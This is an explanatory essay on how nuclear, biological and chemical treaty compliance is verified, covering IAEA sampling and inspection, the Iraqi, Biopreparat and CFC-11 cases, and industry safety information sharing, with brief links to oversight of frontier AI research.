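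The 2022 glossary keeps the quantities and conversion times. It no longer lists the three goals among its safeguards concepts, although it still links inspection frequency to timeliness goals. IAEA (2022) attributes much of the change between the editions to a greater emphasis on each state's nuclear activities as a whole. Even in 2001, the agency could accept longer intervals in a state where it had found no sign of undeclared work.

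### How many cans to open

Suppose the plant has 200 cans, each declared to hold 0.8 kg of plutonium. To obtain 8 kg, a cheat would have to empty ten of them and falsify their labels. Inspectors want a good chance of picking at least one of the ten.

If they choose *n* cans at random from a total of *N*, any particular can escape inspection with probability 1 − n/N. All *d* falsified cans escape with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the risk of failure that the inspectors will accept, gives the IAEA's sampling rule:

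n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

For a 90% chance of detection, β is 0.1. With 200 cans and ten falsified, the formula gives 41.1, which the IAEA rounds up to 42. If only one can is false, inspectors must open 180. The agency's usual low, medium and high levels of detection are 20%, 50% and 90%, and they require very different amounts of work:

| Falsified cans among 200 | 20% detection | 50% detection | 90% detection |
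|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 180 |
| 2 | 22 | 59 | 137 |
| 10 | 5 | 14 | 42 |

Small diversions take far more measurements to detect. If one-tenth as many cans are false, inspectors need more than four times as many measurements for a 90% chance of detection, and eight times as many for a 20% chance. This is another reason to have a significant quantity, because without a minimum theft to look for, inspectors would have to open nearly everything.

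The formula gives a slightly larger sample than necessary because it treats each false can's chance of escaping selection as independent. The exact calculation for ten false cans gives a sample of 41, and *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* finds that the two answers never differ by more than three in cases relevant to safeguards. A bigger problem is that the formula assumes all cans hold the same amount. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989) notes that this assumption is usually untrue to some extent. A cheat who chose the fullest cans would need to falsify fewer of them, so the sample might be too small.

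Inspectors can pick a can that has been tampered with and still fail to detect the theft. Instead of emptying ten cans, the cheat could take 5% from all 200 and end up with the same 8 kg. Every can the inspectors chose would then hold less than declared, but a crude radiation check might not reveal the shortfall in any of them. The IAEA therefore divides its sample, using quick tests on many cans to find large shortfalls and slower, more precise measurements on a few to find small ones.

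### When the risk of discovery deters cheating

Inspectors don't have to catch every cheat if the prospect of being caught is frightening enough. In the simplest inspection game, a violator gains G if nobody detects the violation and loses L if inspectors do. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth on average

(1 − p)G − pL

If complying is worth zero, cheating has no expected benefit once the probability of detection, p, reaches G/(G + L), where G is the gain from cheating undetected and L is the loss from being caught. Inspectors therefore need a 20% chance of detection when the loss is four times the gain, and an 80% chance when the loss is a quarter of the gain.

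Penalties can therefore greatly reduce inspection work. If ten of 200 cans are false, inspectors need to open five for a 20% chance of detection and 30 for an 80% chance. If only one is false, they need to open 40 or 160, respectively.

But the model assumes that punishment always follows detection. Suppose governments act on only one proven case in five, and an unpunished violator keeps its gain. Even with a loss four times the gain, the required chance of detection rises from 20% to 100%. If governments act less often than that, no amount of inspection will deter this violator. Hoffman and colleagues' finding on enforcement is at least consistent with this.

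The model also leaves out false alarms. If each statistical test has a 1% false alarm rate, an honest plant that undergoes 100 tests a year will face about one false alarm annually. If honest states expect to be punished for such errors, they have less reason to comply. The model leaves out timing too, which matters because a state that finishes a bomb before anyone notices may be too dangerous to punish. Finally, it leaves out how inspectors choose to use their limited budgets. A cheat who can predict their visits faces a much lower risk of being caught than average.

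Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that fear of punishment is only one of several reasons people and companies usually obey the law. For a government, G might be its own survival, which is hard to compare with a trade sanction. The formula shows how detection and punishment depend on each other, but it can't be used to calculate a safe inspection rate for a real country.

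### Visiting a plant or staying there

Periodic visits suit material accounting because a missing can of material will still be missing when inspectors arrive, but other kinds of evidence can disappear between visits. Suppose a plant skips a safety procedure and all signs of this vanish after three days. An inspector who comes on one random day each month has about a 10% chance of arriving in time, and one who comes on one random day each week has about a 43% chance. An inspector who is always on site will be there in time but may still fail to recognise the signs.

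The IAEA can keep inspectors at the largest plutonium plants almost permanently. Its agreements cap the number of routine inspector-days per year at such plants at 30 times the square root of the amount of plutonium in kilograms. This allows about 1,340 inspector-days a year at the imaginary fuel plant, or nearly four inspectors every day, compared with 50 inspector-days a year at an ordinary reactor.

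The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has gone further by posting resident inspectors at reactors, though its job is to ensure safety rather than detect diversion. Its inspectors used to travel from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the sites, according to *Is It Working*, an audit of the programme that replaced this system. After a trial that began in 1974, the commission started posting resident inspectors in 1978, at first to 20 sites. The accident at Three Mile Island the following year sped up the expansion, and by 1981 every operating plant had residents, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

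An early report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on its resident inspector programme explained that residents walked around the plant without an escort, fetched documents themselves and went directly to the employees they wanted to question. An inspector who depends on the operator for access, documents and interviews sees a more carefully prepared plant. The programme's original aims also included better incident response (NRC 1997), as the commission wanted people on site who already knew the plant when something went wrong. Scher cites the residents as a precedent for full-time auditors inside AI developers.

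Congress had two worries about resident inspectors. The first was that one person might not understand every system in a nuclear plant, so specialists from the NRC's regional offices still visit. The NRC also generally assigns at least two residents to each site, and three where there are three reactors. The second and harder problem was that inspectors who spent years among the plant's staff might start to see things the way the staff did.

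The NRC planned to move resident inspectors at least every five years. But it held back from doing so because it feared that many would resign, since moving cost an inspector an average of $7,700 beyond what the government reimbursed, according to *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. A later NRC background paper (2022) gives a limit of seven years at any one plant. Residents must also disclose earlier relationships with plant staff or contractors, and the NRC discourages them from attending social events with employees. They also inspect other sites, so they can compare their own plant with others.

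A seven-year limit still leaves plenty of time for inspectors to befriend plant staff. Many residents have had much shorter stays. In 2002, senior residents had spent a median of about three years at their current site, according to NRC staffing data. Frequent moves also cause problems, because a new inspector has to learn how the plant operates, partly from the people he or she is there to watch. A second resident helps if the two don't leave at the same time.

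## How are secret state programmes found?

To find a plant that a state has not declared, someone must notice a sign of it from outside, and then someone with enough authority must inspect the site.

Iraq and the Soviet Union ran large weapons programmes for years while they belonged to the treaties that banned them. The illegal production of CFC-11, a gas covered by the Montreal Protocol, was a lesser offence, and factories, rather than a government, were probably responsible. But scientists measured it from hundreds of kilometres away, so it is the best test of how much outsiders can learn without entering a country.

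### Iraq before the Gulf War

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre just south of Baghdad, twice a year. They checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that these facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq used other buildings there to develop ways of making bomb material. Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, says the programme went undetected for a decade.

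Routine inspections succeeded in their limited task of checking what Iraq had declared. When inspectors returned after the war, they found the highly enriched reactor fuel intact. The IAEA could in principle ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had no hard information about where to look.

Dillon and Baute, who both led the IAEA's Iraq team, write in *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq* that press reports from the late 1980s should have aroused suspicion, and that intelligence agencies presumably knew more but didn't share it. They blame the design of the safeguards system rather than the people who ran it. That is mostly fair, although the agency could have read the press reports without any new legal power.

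### How the Iraqi programme came to light

After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered the country in April 1991 to declare everything related to nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect it. Dillon and Baute say this gave inspectors rights of access far beyond what any state would grant voluntarily.

Iraq first claimed to have nothing to declare. It then declared 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium plant at Al Qaim, according to an IAEA text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Iraq left out two uranium enrichment plants, at Tarmiya and Sharqat, and the weapons centre at Al Atheer.

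The first inspection team arrived in May and found that Iraq had stripped the suspect buildings and scattered rubble over the traces. Iraq said Tarmiya made electrical transformers, but the inspectors noticed an enormous power supply and rows of identical electrical cabinets, which a transformer factory would not need.

Soon after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Specialists who had worked on the Manhattan Project studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya, and it became clearer that Iraq had been building calutrons and that the discs were their magnets. A calutron sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter uranium-235 atoms curve more sharply and can be collected separately. The United States had abandoned this method after the Second World War, and *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* notes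 that the details had been publicly available for decades.

In June the second team went to a military camp where Iraq had taken the equipment. Guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The team then went to another camp without warning. While the guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove through village markets to cut it off, and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment.

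Iraq then admitted to enriching uranium and to holding almost 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, some of it imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. It still denied wanting a bomb. In September, a team of inspectors acting on intelligence from member states went to two buildings in central Baghdad that were full of documents. Iraqi officials seized the first batch and returned it the next morning with papers missing, but some inspectors had hidden documents in their clothes, including a progress report from the weapons centre. At the second building, the Iraqis kept the team in a car park for several days because it wouldn't hand over the papers it had found.

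Dillon and Baute put the programme's cost at more than $3 billion. The two calutron plants would together have made about 20 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one bomb of the kind Iraq was designing. *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* gives higher costs, $5 billion at first and later double that, and cites the inspector David Kay's estimate of 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

Iraq had produced very little enriched uranium by the time of the war. It told inspectors that it had made 640 grams enriched to an average of 7.2% and some 685 grams at 3%, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq’s Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*. Together these contained roughly 67 grams of uranium-235, far below the IAEA's 25 kg threshold for a possible bomb. But after invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash project to get highly enriched uranium more quickly, by extracting it from the reactor fuel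 that the IAEA was safeguarding. Inspectors visited only every six months, so they might not have noticed until Iraq had made the metal parts for a bomb.

Even with sweeping powers, the inspectors took years to establish the full extent of Iraq's nuclear programme. They suspected that Iraq had developed its centrifuges at Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad, but had contradictory evidence until August 1995. That month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, left for Jordan. The Iraqi government expected him to talk, so it confirmed the site and handed over documents it claimed to have found on his chicken farm. Kamel told the IAEA little that was new about the nuclear work.

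Baute points out that inspectors had broadly uncovered the programme before this. That is true of the calutrons, but gaps remained, including the centrifuge site and Iraq's progress in designing a weapon.

### The Additional Protocol

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. It was a response to the agency's trouble with undeclared material in Iraq and North Korea. The IAEA's *Additional Protocol* explains that the agency could already collect environmental samples and use satellite images under its existing agreements. The agency needed new legal authority to demand more information and enter more places.

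Ordinary safeguards follow nuclear material, so a workshop that makes centrifuges but contains no uranium can fall outside them. The Protocol closes much of this gap. It requires a state to declare its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, every stage of that cycle from uranium mines to nuclear waste, and the manufacture and export of nuclear-related equipment (Congressional Research Service, 2017). The IAEA can then compare one country's reported exports with what the buyer has declared.

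Inspectors can also enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' in some circumstances. At Tuwaitha, this would have given them access to the other three-quarters of the site. Away from declared sites, they can ask to take environmental samples, though a state that can't provide access may offer a nearby location or another way to answer the inspectors' question.

Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in individual dust particles. A plant that enriches uranium to bomb grade sheds particles that a plant making ordinary reactor fuel does not, and even careful cleaning tends to miss some. Baute ranks this method among the most effective tools in nuclear verification.

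To decide where to take swipe samples, the IAEA uses satellite images, trade records, published research and intelligence from its members. It also works out the routes by which each state could obtain bomb material, including through secret plants, and estimates how long each would take. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) sorts these routes into those needing up to two years, two to five years, and longer. The IAEA gives more attention to shorter routes and those involving more sensitive material.

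Baute argues that with the Protocol's powers, inspectors would have stopped Iraq from doing most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That seems right, but Tarmiya is a harder case, because it was supposedly a transformer factory and inspectors would have needed a reason to ask about it. Iraq might also have refused to sign the Protocol.

States can refuse to adopt an Additional Protocol. On 30 June 2025, 144 states had one in force, including 138 with comprehensive safeguards agreements, and another 47 had a safeguards agreement without a Protocol. By June 2026, the number with both a Protocol and a comprehensive agreement had reached 140, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA6月理事会* (2026). Those 140 are about three-quarters of the states without nuclear weapons. Iran signed a Protocol in 2003 but stopped applying it in 2021.

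The IAEA has not finished checking every state bound by the Protocol. In its report for 2025, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states with both agreements, and it was still evaluating another 63, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*. It therefore could not yet rule out undeclared material or activities in nearly half of these states.

### Biopreparat and the anthrax at Sverdlovsk

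The Soviet Union helped launch the Biological Weapons Convention, then created Biopreparat before the treaty took effect. Officially, Biopreparat was a civilian organisation that developed vaccines and medicines, and some of its plants did make them, but its institutes also secretly worked on weapons using plague, anthrax and smallpox. The earlier figure of more than 50,000 staff may include people outside Biopreparat, since some histories count 30,000 to 40,000 within it. The armed forces also ran their own laboratories. Many workers knew only their own task and a cover story for the rest.

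No inspector had a right to visit any of these places. A member state that suspected another of violating the convention could ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Wasil and colleagues blame the convention's failure to detect the programme on its lack of verification and its reliance on what states reported about themselves.

The first public sign came from an accident. In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1980, the United States said it suspected a leak from a military laboratory. But anthrax also occurs naturally in livestock, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-standing opponent of biological weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible. Outside investigators could not visit the city to find out which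 explanation was right.

Meselson got there in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists had kept notes and tissue samples from the autopsies. The damage to the victims' chests suggested that they had breathed in spores, whereas people who eat infected meat usually have damage in the gut.

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) describe the rest of the work in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. They identified victims from official lists, gravestones and interviews with families, then mapped where each person had lived and worked. At least 66 people had died. Most victims had spent their days in a narrow strip about 4 km long that ran south from the military laboratory to the edge of the city. Animals had died farther along the same line, in villages up to 50 km away. Weather records showed that the wind blew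 in this direction on 2 April, shortly before people fell ill.

Bad meat would not have killed people and animals in a line that matched the wind. The team concluded that the laboratory had released anthrax spores into the air, perhaps less than a gram. This is strong evidence of a leak, but it can't show what the spores were for. The convention allows research on defences against anthrax, so a leak from a lawful project could have caused the same pattern of deaths. The laboratory also belonged to the army, so the outbreak provided no direct evidence about Biopreparat.

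Outsiders learned of Biopreparat's purpose from people who had helped run it. Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described its organisation and weapons work. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account. Their seniority mattered because compartmentalisation kept most of their colleagues from seeing enough of the programme to expose it.

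Britain and the United States raised Pasechnik's information privately with Moscow, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. The Soviet hosts had cleaned up in advance, and they kept the visitors out of some areas and withheld some answers. The visitors saw large fermenters and chambers for testing airborne germs, which seemed excessive for civilian or defensive research, but they found no weapons.

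President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and Russia agreed to more visits to civilian sites, some of which took place in 1993 and 1994. Russia insisted on visiting American and British sites in return, including drug company plants, and the arrangement gradually ended in the mid-1990s. Russia never opened its main military laboratories to the foreign teams. The visits partly support the American argument against the 2001 inspection protocol, because experts who knew exactly where to go still struggled to prove what the equipment was for. But those experts left more suspicious than they had arrived, which might count as a success for a modest inspection system.

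### The return of CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors to search for secret factories. Governments report how much of each chemical they produce, and reported production of CFC-11 had been close to zero since 2006. But scientists in research networks also measure the gas in the air at remote stations, independently of those reports.

The concentration should have gone on falling steadily as sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroyed the gas. Instead, the fall slowed by about half after 2012. To work out the emissions behind this, scientists treat the atmosphere rather like a leaking tank:

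emissions = change in the amount present + amount destroyed

The amount destroyed each year is the amount present divided by the gas's lifetime, about 52 years for CFC-11. For example, if the concentration is 245 parts per trillion, the atmosphere destroys about 4.7 in a year. If the concentration falls by only 2.0 that year, new emissions must have added 2.7. Some years later the concentration is 230, so the atmosphere destroys about 4.4 in a year. If the concentration now falls by only 1.0, emissions must have added 3.4. Each part per trillion is about 23,000 tonnes of CFC-11, so annual emissions have risen by about 16,000 tonnes while the concentration kept falling.

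Montzka and colleagues (2018) did this calculation more carefully in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 25%, or 13,000 tonnes a year (plus or minus 5,000).

The team thought that unreported production was the most likely cause of the apparent increase. The gap in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by half, which pointed to a new source in the north. At a station in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall together with other industrial gases. There were two possible innocent explanations. Changes in the upper atmosphere might have slowed the gas's destruction, and the team's more detailed models suggested that this could account for up to half of the apparent increase. Old insulating foam, which contains CFC-11, might also have been leaking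 faster.

Remote stations are good at measuring the world's total but poor at finding a source, because the air that reaches them is well mixed. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations closer to the mainland, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. These stations take frequent readings, which jump when the wind brings polluted air from the mainland. The researchers used a weather model to trace the air back over the places it had crossed, then calculated which pattern of emissions on the ground would best reproduce the jumps.

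They found that eastern China emitted 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The uncertainty was plus or minus 3,000 tonnes (one standard deviation), so a rise is likely but its size is quite unclear. This rise accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. The rest might also have come from China, or from parts of the world with no suitable station nearby.

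Neither study could identify a factory. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, made faster progress in 2018 by contacting Chinese foam manufacturers, 18 of which acknowledged using CFC-11. China then stepped up inspections and enforcement.

Global CFC-11 emissions fell quickly. In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka and colleagues (2021) estimated that they dropped by 18,000 tonnes, plus or minus 6,000, in that single year. A companion study by Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their earlier level. New foam made with the gas will still leak for decades. About six years passed between the first rise in emissions and the publication of a suspected region.

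### Which signs are worth watching for?

| Sign | What it helped to reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical traces | Enriched uranium dust, the Sverdlovsk leak, CFC-11 production | May identify a substance but not its purpose |
| Purchases | Iraq's centrifuge work | Many of the goods have lawful uses |
| People | Biopreparat's purpose and structure | Few know enough, and they may exaggerate |
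| Outside intelligence | Where Iraq had moved its magnets | Its owners may withhold or misread it |

Physical traces are hardest to hide when production is large and the substance is rare in nature. CFC-11 was ideal for detection because it has no significant natural source, survives for decades and spreads around the world. A well-sealed laboratory that grows anthrax leaves no comparable trace. The anthrax work at Sverdlovsk became visible only because spores leaked.

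Iraq's purchases could have exposed its enrichment programme much sooner. Dillon and Baute report that inspectors destroyed or disabled more than 500 tonnes of special aluminium alloys and about 80 tonnes of maraging steel, a very strong steel suitable for centrifuges, all bought for the programme. Foreign suppliers also provided know-how. Each seller saw only its own order, and nobody with the authority to act had put the orders together.

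Documents and people are the best evidence of a programme's purpose, which other signs often leave unclear. But a defector may be seeking asylum or hoping to provoke a war, and outsiders can rarely check the story on their own. Baute suggests that inspectors on the ground could easily have settled many of the concerns that defectors raised about Iraq, but there were no inspections there for nearly four years after December 1998. Satellite images also needed checking on the ground, because a photograph of a roof doesn't show what is happening under it.

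The danger of relying on such evidence became clear in Iraq in 2003. In March, after about three months of renewed inspections (247 at 147 sites), the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded anyway, and its search teams later found nothing that contradicted the agency's finding.

Outside intelligence about Iraq was right about the magnets in 1991 and wrong about a revived programme in 2003. Inspectors on the ground could test it both times. This is a good argument for sharing tips with inspectors early, and for having inspectors treat them as leads rather than findings.

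### The programmes nobody found

Concealment eventually failed in all of these cases, so they may make hidden programmes look easier to find than they are. As an invented example, if every secret programme had a 7% chance of being exposed each year, about half would still be secret after ten years. The exposed half would have stayed secret for about five years on average, and anyone who studied only those would think five years was typical. If all the programmes continued until they were exposed, the true average would be about 14 years.

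South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before its president, F. W. de Klerk, announced their existence in 1993. It had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it built them. Foreign governments had long suspected a weapons programme, but confirmation came from South Africa's voluntary disclosure.

When a government falls, outsiders can sometimes check for secret programmes, including any that nobody had detected. The search of Iraq after 2003 tested the inspectors' earlier work in this way, and they did well. But Iraq is only one case and had already undergone years of inspections, so it is a poor guide to countries that have never allowed them.

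The objection therefore rules out any confident estimate of how often or how quickly overseers detect secret programmes. It weakens the case for looking beyond declared sites much less, because Iraq alone shows that a state can keep honest accounts at one building while running a weapons programme next door. It also suggests caution about smaller projects. The Iraqi and Soviet programmes needed thousands of workers and large plants, and a programme that needed neither would give outsiders fewer signs to notice.

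## What makes rivals share information about accidents and dangers?

Iraqi and Soviet officials hid their weapons programmes on purpose. Knowledge of a danger can also stay inside a closed group with little effort to hide it, because the people who have it see no reason to pass it on, or mention it once and forget about it. This happened in the Soviet nuclear power industry with a flaw in the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl.

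### A known flaw at Chernobyl

Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them into a reactor should slow the chain reaction. Most RBMK rods also carried a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When an operator pulled such a rod all the way out, its graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 m of water beneath it. When the rod went back in, the graphite displaced this water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up for the first few seconds. With nearly all the rods out and the reactor already unstable, an emergency shutdown could raise the power.

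Engineers measured this effect in late 1983, during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Unit 4 of Chernobyl, the reactor that later exploded. According to a Soviet commission's account in IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the chief designer told the other RBMK plants about the problem and promised to correct the design, but didn't. He also suggested limiting the number of rods that operators could withdraw completely, but nobody added the limit to the operating rules. Many people apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never arise, but almost exactly those conditions arose during a test on 26 April 1986.

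The plant had therefore received some kind of warning, and the failure was mostly in ignoring it. The operators knew less. They had a rule to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but they thought it was meant to keep the power evenly spread. Nobody had told them that breaking the rule could make the shutdown system dangerous. The number was also hard to check, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 m from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes.

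In 1975, an accident at the Leningrad nuclear plant exposed weaknesses in the type of reactor also used at Chernobyl, but Chernobyl's staff didn't know what had caused it. Leningrad belonged to the ministry that built nuclear weapons, and Chernobyl to the electricity ministry. In 1976, experts called for a faster shutdown system, but engineers installed one only after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. It cut the time to insert the control rods from 18 seconds to 2.5.

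Soviet experts then hid the flaw from foreigners, blaming the operators and leaving out the control rods at an IAEA meeting in Vienna in August 1986. Western analysts, who couldn't get their calculations to match the speed of the explosion, worked out that the rods might have contributed, and Soviet experts admitted it in 1987. In 1992 the IAEA's advisers revised their verdict to put more weight on the reactor's design. They still weren't certain that the rods triggered the explosion, and they still faulted the operators for improvising when the test went wrong. A clearer warning might not have saved the reactor, but it would have given the operators a strong reason to stop.

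### How American nuclear operators check one another

Open societies can fail in the same way. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water, but they noticed the valve in time. Engineers at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to warn its other customers, but it hadn't done so by March 1979, when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there also cut back the cooling water, but for much longer, and about half the core melted. The companies were free to share warnings but had no reliable routine for doing so.

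Sharing information is most valuable for rare events. Suppose a fault appears once in every 50 years of running a reactor. A company with one reactor would wait 50 years on average to see it, while an industry with 70 reactors, roughly the number in the United States at the time, would see it about every nine months.

In December 1979 American nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which collects reports of faults and near misses and sends warnings to all its members. It also inspects their plants roughly every two years. Its teams include staff on loan from other companies, who spend a couple of weeks watching shifts, following maintenance crews and questioning managers. These visitors know from their own plants where people cut corners, and they take useful ideas back to their companies.

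INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5 and keeps the grades from the public. But the chief executives hear them at a closed annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant is embarrassed in front of the people whose opinion probably matters most to him. A poor grade also raises insurance costs, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators own, considers the grades when setting premiums.

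The executives put up with this because the industry believed that another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power throughout the country. Joseph Rees named his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* after this belief. Most electricity companies also had local monopolies then, so they didn't lose customers by helping a neighbour run its reactor better.

INPO's governance still looks rather cosy. Its description of itself in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* lists a board of 12 chief executives and two presidents, all from member companies. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, pressure from peers worked much better once a regulator had shut the plant. INPO had criticised the management for years without getting enough change. The NRC closed the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter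 to the company's board, and the company's top two executives soon left.

American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. In 1980 they produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have by running at full power all year, and since about 2000 they have produced around 90%. Unplanned shutdowns have also become much rarer. But it is hard to tell how much of this is due to INPO, because every operator joined, leaving no similar plants for comparison, and a lot else changed. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits INPO, the companies' own safety culture, the regulator and a new focus on the biggest risks. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and the sale of plants to larger specialist operators were associated with a 10% rise in output.

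In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gives the operating companies most of the credit. That seems fair, and modest coming from INPO. The institute probably helped, since it spread the kind of warnings that did not spread before 1979, but nobody can say how much. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators set up a worldwide version, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which included Soviet plants.

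### Reporting mistakes in aviation

INPO works through companies, while aviation has a system for individuals, who have more reason to keep quiet because they may be reporting their own mistakes.

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the approach instructions. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

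The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited reports of such incidents in 1975 and promised leniency. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA understood aircraft and had no power to punish pilots.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics who use the Aviation Safety Reporting System put their names on a detachable strip of the report form. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the person with questions. They then send back the strip with a date stamp and remove identifying details from the report. They alert the FAA, or whoever else can fix the problem, to urgent hazards, and add many of the reports to a public database without names. This protection doesn't cover reports of accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

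The FAA promises not to use the reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it still records the violation but waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who can produce the stamped strip. To qualify, the pilot must have sent the report within ten days, must not have broken the rule deliberately, and must have had no other recorded violation in the past five years. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident therefore has good reason to report it promptly.

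NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, and around 100,000 a year recently. This volume is good evidence that people trust the system, but it doesn't reliably show how often things go wrong, because people choose what to report. They may report more when they fear a penalty or when a hazard has been in the news, so a rise in reports can reflect greater candour without any change in danger.

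### The public's side of the bargain

Confidentiality can hide poor safety performance from the people it endangers. People living near a reactor can't find out whether INPO has given it the lowest grade. In the 1980s a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued to see safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given to the NRC. A federal appeals court ruled against the group in 1992, on the ground that companies do not normally release such material. The NRC's public files contain some early evaluations of named plants, such as Browns Ferry in 1982 and Hatch in 1983, but the NRC (2020) lists their release date as May 2020, nearly forty years later.

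Supporters of keeping grades confidential reply that publishing them would soon make them useless. Managers would hide weaknesses they expected to see reported in a newspaper, and lawyers would argue over every sentence. This is plausible, though people with something to hide would make the same argument.

The objection is much weaker against the aviation system, which hides who made a mistake but publishes the hazard. It is fairly strong against INPO, which hides how well an identifiable company is doing. INPO is tolerable because the NRC has its own inspectors, publishes its own findings and can close a plant. If INPO were the only overseer, the public could rely only on the word of the companies being graded.

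### Helping an adversary to be careful

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code. American officials wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. They made sure the Soviet Union heard about the idea. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, discussed it in a public speech in December 1962.

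Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, asks why the United States managed to share some nuclear safety and security methods with its rivals but not others. He thinks it depends largely on how complicated the method is. For example, an American could explain the principle of a lock on nuclear weapons in a sentence, without revealing anything about an American bomb. Soviet engineers could design their own lock once they knew that one was possible and worth having.

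Complicated methods involve know-how that people pick up by working together and can't easily write down. The adviser has to see how the other side's equipment works, and may reveal weaknesses in their own. Both sides are taking a risk, so in Ding's account the experts need to trust each other already, usually from years of contact on less sensitive subjects.

This fits what happened with Russia. American and Soviet weapons scientists had measured nuclear tests at each other's sites in 1988, and their laboratories began working together in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Soviet system for protecting nuclear material, which had relied on guards, closed cities and paper records, was breaking down. The Americans helped install radiation detectors, barriers and computerised records inside some of the most secret places in Russia.

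The United States cooperated less closely with China. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that both countries sought scientific cooperation after their political opening in the early 1970s, and that China was eager to learn. Their weapons laboratories began exchanges in the 1990s, but the Clinton administration declined to help China with weapon locks, fearing it would give away too much. By then the best locks were built deep into the weapon, so explaining them could reveal how the weapon worked. In 1999 a congressional report accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the laboratory exchanges stopped.

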